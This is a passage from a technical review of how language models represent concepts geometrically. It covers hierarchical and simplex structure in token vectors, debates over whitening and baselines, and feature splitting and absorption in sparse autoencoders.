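|---|---|---|
| mammal versus bird | mammal versus the rest | 0.82 |
| mammal versus bird | mammal versus fish | 0.50 |
| mammal versus bird | fish versus reptile | 0 |
| mammal versus the rest | bird versus the rest | −0.33 |
| mammal versus bird | bird versus fish | −0.50 |

With k classes, the cosine between the "mammal versus bird" and "mammal versus the rest" directions is √(k / (2(k − 1))). This is 0.87 for three classes and falls toward 0.71 as k grows.

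Two directions for "mammal" can therefore be 60 degrees apart even though "mammal" is a single corner with no subtypes or contexts of its own. Both directions also detect mammals well. If mammals and birds are ten standard deviations apart, mammals and fish are five apart along the "mammal versus bird" direction, so a new threshold can separate them with 99.4% accuracy. The old threshold, midway between mammals and birds, would classify about half of all fish as mammals, because the fish corner lies exactly on it.

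Measurements of languages in LLaMA-2 follow this pattern. Park, Choe and Veitch estimated each direction between two languages from 22 to 46 pairs of translated words. After whitening, "English to French" had a high absolute cosine with "French to German" and "French to Spanish", which also involve French, and was nearly perpendicular to "German to Spanish". The ordinary cosine was low in all three cases, so it did not reveal the shared French corner.

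In an irregular simplex, the cosine between two contrasts that share a corner can take almost any value. For example, if mammals lie far from birds and fish, which lie close together, then "mammal versus bird" and "mammal versus fish" are almost parallel. Researchers should therefore check whether two directions for a concept used the same kind of negative examples before interpreting a low cosine between them.

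### Where the theory stops

Even at the final layer, the theory doesn't rule out side effects from steering. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that steering can leave the log odds between particular words unchanged and still change their probabilities, because other words may gain or lose probability. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs towards third-person forms by adding a probe's direction, unrelated words such as "to" gained probability along the way. A steering test can therefore show side effects that a test of log odds between chosen pairs would miss.

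Right angles also don't show that a model uses the hierarchy in its computations. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) obtained approximately the same right angles from a simple rule that words appear together more often the closer they are in WordNet.

The larger gap is that the theory describes the final layer, while researchers usually take truth and refusal directions from earlier ones. Later layers transform a push made in a middle layer before it reaches the softmax, so no single dot product gives the change in log odds, and whitening the token vectors doesn't tell us how to measure angles there. Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied middle layers using linear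 maps from child concepts to their parents. The maps often recovered the right parent for places, people and organisms that were not in the maps' training data. This is evidence that the hierarchy can be read linearly, but it doesn't test whether the steps of the hierarchy are perpendicular.

Truth doesn't fit the theory's definition of an attribute either, because no set of output tokens is the set of true ones. "Paris" can make one sentence true and another false. Refusal comes closer, since many refusals open with the same few words, but whether a model refuses depends on the whole answer. Treating "truth about cities" as a child of "truth" therefore relies on an analogy with mammals and animals.

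The cosines between simplex contrasts carry over more safely because they depend only on geometry. If the mean activations of several classes are equally far apart at some layer, the differences between those means will have the cosines in the table, regardless of what the classes are or how the model uses them.

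## Tests of the hierarchy theory in trained models

Park and colleagues tested their theory on Google's Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary and represents each with 2,048 numbers. They repeated the noun experiments on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, with largely similar results. They took their categories from WordNet, which arranges sets of synonyms, called synsets, from general to specific. A word counted as a mammal if it belonged to the synset "mammal" or to any synset below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, then dropped every synset with fewer than 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets.

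### Fitting a direction to a list of words

According to the theory, all mammal words should have nearly the same dot product with the mammal direction. To find such a direction, Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which a class is compact and far from everything else:

direction for "mammal" ∝ Cov(mammal words)⁻¹ × (average mammal word)

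All the vectors are whitened token vectors. The length of ℓ_mammal is the average projection of the mammal words onto its direction. The formula uses no negative examples, because whitening puts the average token at the origin and every category is compared with that average. A different choice of negatives therefore can't be the reason two directions differ here.

For each synset, Park and colleagues fitted the direction to 70% of the words and scored the other 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The words used for fitting average exactly 1 by construction, so only the held-out words test the theory. For most synsets, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector of "Tuesday", and fitted the directions again. The held-out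 words then scored close to 0.

This is good evidence that Gemma's token vectors encode WordNet categories linearly, but weaker evidence for the theory, which also requires birds to score zero on the mammal direction. Few random tokens are animals, so a comparison with random tokens hardly tests that requirement.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of steering at the final layer. A push of length 1 from "plant" towards "animal" raises the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. As the theory predicts, the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word barely change on average (−0.06). But the standard deviation across pairs of words is 1.22, so the push does change the odds for many individual pairs. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by 3.4. Two other examples, a push from "fluid" to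 "solid" and one from "scientist" to "contestant", raised the target log odds by more (9.8 and 14.4), with similar variation across pairs in the log odds that should stay fixed.

### Bleggs and rubes

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection to treating the right angles and simplices as evidence for the hierarchy theory. Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on five "categories" of about 100 unrelated objects each, and the plots showed right angles and a simplex, much like the plots for animals. Real animal categories also formed simplices when the token vectors came from a random, untrained matrix.

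They blame whitening, which makes token vectors more nearly perpendicular to one another. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem. Their example has six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. The tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

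Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues represent "blegg" by the sum a + b + c. This sum fails part (a) of the theorem, the right angle between a parent and the step from parent to child, because its dot product with a − (a + b + c) is 1 − 3 = −2. The example works with Park and colleagues' scaling, in which every blegg word projects onto the blegg vector as exactly that vector:

ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c) / 3

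The dot product of ℓ_blegg with a and the squared length of ℓ_blegg are now both 1/3, so ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg is perpendicular to ℓ_blegg. The step from lant to nant, b − a, is perpendicular to both ℓ_blegg and ℓ_blegg − ℓ_rube, which gives parts (b) and (c).

The parent in this example is only the average of three children that share nothing, so it is another pooled direction.

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are typically close to perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.02. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the theorem should hold to roughly that accuracy for arbitrary categories.

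The simplices are even easier to get, because a few points in so large a space almost always form one. It is also unsurprising that the words of each category gather near its corner in the plots. Park and colleagues fitted the directions to the same words they plotted, and a hundred vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always have some direction on which they all score the same, whatever the words mean.

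### What the added baselines rescue

The test measures the cosine between the parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors, which should be zero if the theory holds. The authors conceded that the paper's first version lacked baselines, and they added several.

| Token vectors | Parent | Words used for fitting | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | true | all | close to 0 |
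| real | random synset | all | far from 0 |
| shuffled | true | all | close to 0 |
| real | true | separate 70% samples for parent and child | close to 0 |
| shuffled | true | separate 70% samples for parent and child | around −0.2 |

The random parents show that a child's vector doesn't pass the test just by being perpendicular to the parent's. If an unrelated child and parent have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the child's vector minus the parent's has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent's. To pass, that cosine must be zero, which requires the child's dot product with the parent to equal the parent's squared length.

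Nested word lists produce this equality automatically, which is why the shuffled vectors pass in the third row, and why the bleggs pass too. Park and colleagues prove this for simple averages, which behave much like the directions they fit. If the parent's words are 200 perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the child's words are 50 of those, the parent's average has a squared length of 1/200. Its dot product with the child's average is also 1/200, because each of the child's words is one of the 200.

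To break the nesting, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each synset, so some of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. The shuffled vectors no longer passed the test for right angles, but the real ones still did. They conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

Sampling alone would make the shuffled vectors fail by about as much as they did. If we repeat the calculation for simple averages with separate 70% samples, the expected cosine is −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 when it has a quarter. With shuffled vectors, a category's average depends entirely on which words are sampled. The real vectors pass because the average vector for mammals is much the same whichever mammal words we sample. The earlier test on held-out words had already shown nearly the same thing.

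The baselines therefore answer part of the objection. WordNet categories have stable directions that random lists of words lack, so the right angles persist when the sample changes. But the test doesn't establish that the parent is a real concept. Suppose we invent a parent category, "mammal or kitchen tool", and the average vectors of its two halves are perpendicular and equally long. The parent's average is then half of their sum. Its dot product with the mammal average equals the parent's squared length, so the invented category passes, and it keeps passing with separate samples as long as the two averages are stable. Neither the random parents nor the shuffled vectors rule this out. The baselines don't support the simplex plots either, since plots of random categories look much the same.

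The result depends on whitening. When the same test used the ordinary dot product of centred token vectors, the cosines were not close to zero. Researchers who compare truth or refusal directions usually use the ordinary cosine, so they shouldn't expect these right angles even if the concepts are nested.

### Siblings that resemble each other

Comparing sibling concepts reveals more about families than checking for right angles does. Siblings in a family, such as "mammal" and "bird", share a component and should therefore have a positive cosine, whereas siblings among the bleggs are perpendicular.

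Park and colleagues compared every pair of noun synsets and found that the cosines followed the WordNet hierarchy, with siblings clearly similar. After shuffling, parents still resembled their children because they shared words, but siblings were nearly perpendicular. The few words shared by sibling categories can't explain the siblings' original similarity, since shuffling preserves those overlaps.

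Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues presented a plot in which the sibling concepts "joy" and "sadness" appeared perpendicular, and they objected that opposites should point in opposite directions. The reply to them was that the plot used no estimate of the joy vector. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors in this space. A positive cosine makes sense if both vectors contain a part for "emotion". In the simple family model, 0.22 means that the specific components are almost twice as long as the shared one.

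This similarity also counts against the exact version of Theorem 4, under which siblings should be perpendicular. The measured siblings instead appear to share a component.

### A family from word counts

Nava and Wyart offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to do anything with the hierarchy. They counted how often pairs of nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, corrected for how common each noun is, and compared the result with the number of steps between the nouns in WordNet. The average association fell steeply with distance, roughly as

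f(distance) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance)

Each step therefore cuts the association to about 29% of its previous value.

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, arranges its vectors so that their dot products approximate such associations. If the fitted rule held exactly, all the vectors would have the same length. Each word's vector would equal 0.29 times its parent's vector plus a remainder perpendicular to the parent's vector, and the remainders of siblings would be perpendicular to one another. This is the family model with a small shared component, since the cosine between siblings would be only 0.29 squared, or about 0.08. A family of directions can therefore arise from word co-occurrence alone.

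Nava and Wyart derive a more detailed prediction about principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In a symmetrical tree of organisms, the first component should have the same sign for every word. The second should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Broad divisions come first because they involve more words.

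To test this, they sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words. They measured how closely the space spanned by the leading components of the real vectors matched the predicted space. Both word2vec and Gemma-2B's whitened token vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did, and better than a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors in each tree but swapped their positions. The stricter control comes closer to ruling out the "mammal or kitchen tool" problem because it keeps the same words and changes only how they are grouped.

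Finally, they built vectors from the fitted formula alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them, using separate 70% samples. The steps from parent to child were again almost perpendicular to the parent, and the test again failed with random parents. The cosines weren't exactly zero even though these vectors contained no noise. Even if the right angles come only from word statistics, they would still affect a probe's performance, for better or worse.

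These tests concern relations between concepts. They use one vector per noun and don't compare vectors for the same concept, such as "animal", extracted from different contexts. The token vectors also may not represent what happens earlier in the model. When Nava and Wyart repeated the test on middle-layer activations from Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the match was much weaker, though still better than chance.

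### Parents and children in the middle layers

Sakata and colleagues looked for hierarchies in middle layers. They used prompts of the form "Osaka is part of" and approximated the model's computation from "Osaka" to "Japan" with a matrix. The matrix describes how small changes in the activation of the child ("Osaka") change the later representation of the parent ("Japan"). They fitted a separate matrix for each level of the hierarchy and each of five domains. Running a matrix backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations of places.

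They kept only facts that the model answered correctly and tested on branches not used to fit the matrix. For example, they tested a matrix fitted to places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania on places in Asia and Africa. They counted a prediction as correct if the true parent's direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. For steering, they subtracted one parent's direction and added another's, and counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of a simpler method, which uses the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's direction.

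| Domain | Accuracy, matrix | Accuracy, average | Steering success, matrix | Steering success, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The matrix method did better everywhere, generally by a wider margin for steering. The largest of the four models, Qwen3 14B, was often hard to steer. On a set of examples familiar to all four models, steering succeeded for only 12% of its organisms, though accuracy was 80%.

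Llama's classifications at different levels of the hierarchy sometimes contradict each other. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, and it correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean but then as a fish. The Leping error would be surprising if the direction for a country contained the direction for its region. However, each level has its own matrix, so these errors may come from the method rather than the model's geometry.

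In the experiment closest to the question of families, Sakata and colleagues applied matrices fitted to one domain to another. The matrices often still identified the right parents, but steering success dropped sharply, in some cases almost to zero. The parts of the activation space that the matrices used also overlapped less between domains than within them. The researchers conclude that the part of the representation that affects the model's answer is largely specific to each domain. This resembles a family whose shared component is good enough for detection but too weak for steering.

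The resemblance is loose, though, because the study transferred a matrix for the relation "belongs to" between domains, using about 150 to 250 dimensions, rather than a direction for one concept. Each parent's direction, such as Japan's, came from a single kind of prompt, so the study measures relations between concepts and the transfer of one such relation between domains.

Sakata and colleagues also report that hierarchies in different domains have similar shapes. They compared the clouds of parent directions using a distance that depends on features such as clusters and loops. This distance averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns from other texts. Two clouds can have the same shape and still lie in perpendicular parts of the space, so this similarity doesn't imply that directions transfer between domains.

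### The same words in different prompts

Of the three studies from 2026, only *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) follows the same concept across contexts. Hu, Niu and Varma put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that asked about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or general knowledge. They subtracted each word's activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in another prompt to get its displacement, which shows how the new context moves it. The "shared geometry" in the title is shared between the 23 models they compared, not between contexts.

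Hu and colleagues found that a context does not move every word by the same vector. A uniform shift would leave the directions between words unchanged. In four models at three depths, the first principal component of the displacements accounted for only 7.3 to 14.6% of their variance. They take this to mean that no single direction describes what a context does.

That goes too far, because principal component analysis of this kind subtracts the average displacement before measuring variance. The low percentages describe only what is left after removing the shift that all words share. That shift is large by another of their measurements. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. If the deviations from the average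 are unrelated, the displacements of two words have a cosine of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The displacements therefore have both a shared component and sizeable word-specific ones.

The word-specific parts are partly systematic. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved a shorter distance. Hu and colleagues could also partly predict how unseen words were displaced in one model from the pattern of similarities between displacements in another.

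These displacements form a family for each context, whose members are words. The puzzle of many directions per concept concerns a family for each concept, whose members are contexts. A simple identity connects the two. Let r(cat, P) be the activation for "cat" in prompt P, and let N be the neutral prompt. Then

[r(cat, P) − r(car, P)] − [r(cat, N) − r(car, N)] = displacement of cat − displacement of car

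The left side is the change in the direction from "car" to "cat" when the prompt changes. On the right, the shared part of the displacements cancels, leaving only the word-specific parts. These turn the direction between the words by an amount that depends on their length relative to the distance between the words. Averaging over many animals and many vehicles would cancel some of the turning, but not any part that the animals have in common and the vehicles lack. Hu and colleagues compared each word with itself in another prompt, so they measured positions rather than contrasts such as "animal versus vehicle". The same activations would be enough to calculate the cosine between that contrast in one prompt and in another.

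## Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

Park, Hu and their colleagues chose their words and categories in advance and then measured how the vectors were arranged. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead trains on unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each latent responds to. When they train larger SAEs on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, as we would expect if concepts were families. But the training objective favours narrow latents whether or not they are, so splitting is weaker evidence for families than it seems.

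### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

An SAE approximates an activation x by a weighted sum of decoder directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and fᵢ is the latent's activation strength, which is never negative. Another part of the network, the encoder, computes the strengths from x. Training minimizes

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sparsity cost)

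where λ sets the price of sparsity relative to reconstruction error. The sparsity cost can be the number of active latents or the sum of their strengths, which is easier to optimize. Some designs, such as TopK, have no such term and simply keep the k strongest latents for each activation. Decoder directions usually have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the sum of strengths just by lengthening the directions.

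Suppose a model represents "animal" by a vector p and adds a perpendicular vector c for "dog", both of length 1. The activation is then p + c for "dog" and p for an animal with no latent of its own. An SAE with one latent for p and one for c needs both to reconstruct "dog". If the second latent points along p + c instead, it can reconstruct "dog" by itself, as long as the animal latent is inactive on dogs. The number of active latents for "dog" drops from two to one, and the sum of their strengths drops from 2 to 1.41, the length of p + c. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the second has the lower loss.

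The saving is larger when the children cover every case of the parent. Suppose every animal is a dog, a parrot, a trout or a newt, each with its own perpendicular part. A dictionary with a separate "animal" latent needs five latents and uses two at a time. A dictionary that drops the "animal" latent and includes the parent direction in each child's latent needs four and uses one at a time. If the dictionary had room for only one latent, the best choice would point along the average of the four animals, which is the pooled direction again. A broad latent should therefore split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

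Bricken and colleagues observed feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). One of their examples, recounted in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), is a latent for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Latents for particular kinds of mathematics similarly replaced latents for mathematical text in general.

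*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) points out that if "punctuation mark" splits into "comma", "full stop" and "question mark", no latent for punctuation remains, but the decoder direction of each narrow latent still contains the punctuation direction. The narrow latents therefore form a direction family. In the example with four animals, any two narrow latents have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent.

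### The proof that absorption lowers the loss

Feature absorption occurs when the parent latent remains but does not activate on some of its cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever a child feature appears only together with its parent. They represent the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1. The parent latent's encoder computes the dot product of the activation with p − δc, and the child latent's decoder direction is c + δp, where p and c are the parent and child feature directions.

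On an activation p, the parent latent has strength 1 and the child latent is silent. On p + c, the parent latent has strength 1 − δ and the child latent has strength 1, which gives

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The expected sum of strengths is

P(parent alone) + (2 − δ) × P(parent and child)

so it falls steadily as δ rises. If the parent is present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%, the sum falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

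The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which exaggerates how much absorption reduces the sparsity penalty. The conclusion still holds with directions of length 1, because the sum of strengths on p + c is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If the penalty instead counts active latents, partial absorption doesn't reduce it, and full absorption reduces it by one latent.

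The proof compares SAEs along a single path, so it doesn't show that training ends at full absorption. To see where training does end, Chanin and colleagues built activations from four perpendicular features with the same frequencies and trained SAEs with four latents. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only with another, the parent latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child feature was present, and the child latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features' directions.

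Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another run, the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent latent still fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

### The S-word that the S latent missed

To find absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with undisputed labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation at the new word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They used the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

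No SAE had letter latents that classified as well as the probes. Letter latents in the sparser SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Those in the less sparse SAEs caught more words but also produced more false positives.

One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". Instead, a latent for the various spellings of "short" fired. This latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as the S latent fired on other words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

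Chanin and colleagues then switched off one latent at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. For "short", switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from this latent, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the part of the latent that represents "starts with S", not just the word's identity.

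We can use these cosines to estimate how easy such a family would be to detect. The S latent's cosine with the probe is about 0.6. If the "short" latent overlaps with the probe only through the S latent's direction, its cosine with the S latent is about 0.2 (0.12 divided by 0.6), and its word-specific component is about five times as long as the shared one. Two word latents of this kind would have a cosine of only 0.04 with each other. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is about two standard deviations from the average for random directions. A researcher comparing these latents in pairs could easily miss the component they share, even though the model uses it to spell.

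To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues collected words that a letter's probe classified correctly but all the letter's main latents missed. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and switching it off had a clearly larger effect than switching off any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

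Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. About one random direction in nine would pass the cosine threshold, so the measure depends mainly on the effect of switching latents off. But it misses cases where several latents absorb a letter together or where the main latent fires weakly, so they think it probably underestimates absorption.

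A latent can also split without leaving gaps. In one layer-0 SAE, the concept "starts with L" had one latent for lowercase and another for uppercase. A classifier using both did much better than one using either alone. Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits a problem, because both latents are easy to find and together cover the concept. The gap at "short" is harder to find, since the S latent looks correct on most words a researcher would check.

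### In the model or in the dictionary?

Training an SAE doesn't change the language model, so the activation for "short" contains the same S component whether the SAE assigns it to an S latent or to a latent for "short". In the experiments with four artificial features, the data had only one parent direction, but two decoder directions contained it. Splitting and absorption therefore can't cause the low cosines between directions extracted from examples, though they may at most be another sign of the structure that causes them.

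Families of directions for one concept can also appear where there is no hierarchy. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes by six separate features, where neither colour nor shape is the parent of the other. A small SAE might learn these six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. If the six features are perpendicular and equally long, the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5. The larger dictionary then contains a family of three directions for "blue", although the model has only one.

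Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some added information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. Latents with a close match mostly duplicated existing information and could replace the latents they resembled. Some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which we would not expect if each broad latent simply split into narrower ones.

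They also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

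Narrow latents therefore share meaningful components, but these components need not form a tree. The Einstein latent belongs to a family of scientists and a family of German things, and neither family contains the other. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. The rest could include components specific to single latents, or shared ones that the meta-SAE did not recover.

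Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. We therefore can't infer how many directions a concept has in the model from how many it has in an SAE.

### Dictionaries that keep the parent

Several newer sparse autoencoders are designed to preserve broad latents. If the overlap between narrow latents changes when only the training method changes, part of that overlap must come from the dictionary.

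Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "dog". If the animal latent doesn't fire on "dog", the smallest dictionary's squared error is 2, the squared length of p + c. If it fires with strength 1, the error falls to 1. The animal latent therefore has to fire to reduce this error, and the dog latent in the larger dictionary only has to supply c.

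On artificial data with a known tree of features, a standard SAE learned child latents that resembled their parents, while a Matryoshka SAE learned features close to the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and lower cosines between decoder directions than standard SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. Since both kinds of SAE used activations from the same model, the higher cosines in the standard SAEs partly reflect their training objective.

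Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, instead treat splitting as direct evidence of a hierarchy in the model. Their Hierarchical SAE, trained on Gemma-2-2B, has four dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents and links latents in each to latents in the next larger one. In one of its trees, a latent for science, technology and research links to one for scientific disciplines, which links to one for names such as "biology" and "physics". They report that such links make more sense than links inferred afterwards from separately trained SAEs, and that their SAE matches or exceeds standard ones on the usual benchmarks of feature quality.

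But the method encourages the hierarchy it finds. It assigns each latent to the most similar latent in the next smaller dictionary and leaves only the least similar 20% without a parent. An extra term in the loss penalizes any difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the summed contributions of its children. If only one child is active, this term pulls the child's direction towards the parent's. With the nine coloured shapes, the method would have to assign "blue square" to "blue" or to "square", and either way the result would look like a tree.

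In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show how easily researchers can mistake unrelated latents for parent and child. The usual criterion is that the parent fires whenever the child does. In one of their SAEs, a latent with no interpretable meaning fired on 20% of tokens and met this criterion as the parent of most of the narrower latents they could interpret. Another latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat" met the criterion as its child because the time latent also fired weakly on those words.

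Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition. They train a probe to detect the tokens on which the child latent fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the probe. This condition excludes the political latent. It also comes close to testing for a shared component in the model, because the probe uses the model's activations, though its labels still come from the SAE.

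The Tree SAE allows a child latent to fire only if its parent fires, so the child can't suppress the parent completely, though the parent can still fire too weakly. In tests on GPT-2 Small, both the Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE had clearly less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE, and the Tree SAE produced many more pairs that met both conditions. However, its rigid structure also left it with more latents that never fire, and some of its pairs still fail the new condition.

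Nested SAEs don't outperform others in every comparison. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports tests of full absorption of first letters on GPT-2. Among SAEs with one direction per latent, a BatchTopK SAE with no nesting had the lowest rate, 21.4%, and the nested Matryoshka SAE did no better. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

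### One feature cut into pieces

All these designs assume that the parent and its children each have a direction. Dalili and Mahdavi instead start from the possibility that the concept is a single feature with several dimensions. The months of the year, for example, form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B. A latent has only one direction, so an SAE may need many latents to cover the ring, and each will seem to detect a narrower concept.

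If only one latent can fire for each point on the ring, keeping the reconstruction error within 10% of the ring's radius takes 32 latents, because every point must be within about 5.7 degrees of a decoder direction. If two can fire together, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature with m dimensions, size t and maximum error ε, an SAE that can use only k latents at a time, with k less than m, needs at least

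C × (t/ε)^((m − k)/k)

latents, where C doesn't depend on ε. If one latent fires at a time and the error limit is 10%, the factor after C is 10 for a two-dimensional feature and 100,000 for a six-dimensional one. The number of latents therefore grows exponentially with the feature's dimension. But the growth depends heavily on k. For the six-dimensional feature, the factor falls to 100 if two latents may fire and to 10 if three may. Once six can fire, six directions can span the feature exactly. SAEs often activate 50 or more latents per token, so the bound matters only if the other features in the activation leave few of them for this one.

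In an experiment with artificial features, Dalili and Mahdavi lowered the total number of active latents from 64 to 32. The number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, while for a four-dimensional feature it stayed near 8. Reconstruction got worse, so the extra latents did not fully make up for the tighter limit.

Even without a limit on active latents, an SAE that penalizes the sum of latent strengths lowers its loss by splitting a feature with several dimensions. Two perpendicular directions can reconstruct a point of length 1 halfway between them, with strengths that add up to 1.41. A third latent pointing straight at the point would need a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's space lowers the loss in this way, though they don't extend the result to TopK. A latent for "animal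 plus dog" lowers the penalty for the same reason. A researcher who sees a latent split therefore can't tell from the split alone whether the model contains a tree or a single feature with several dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the Subspace-Aware SAE, replaces single latents with groups of directions that switch on and off together. In their main comparison on GPT-2 Small, their SAE had 4,096 groups of six directions and used 20 groups at a time. The other SAEs had the same total number of directions and about 120 active latents. The tests covered first letters and ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals.

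| Measure | Best SAE with single directions | Subspace-Aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption across ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

In Mistral-7B, one group contained all the months, arranged in a ring in calendar order. Where a month was expected, removing that group's directions from the activation lowered the probability that the model would name one from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the directions of a group for a different concept lowered it only to 84.7%. The model therefore uses something in the month group to produce month names.

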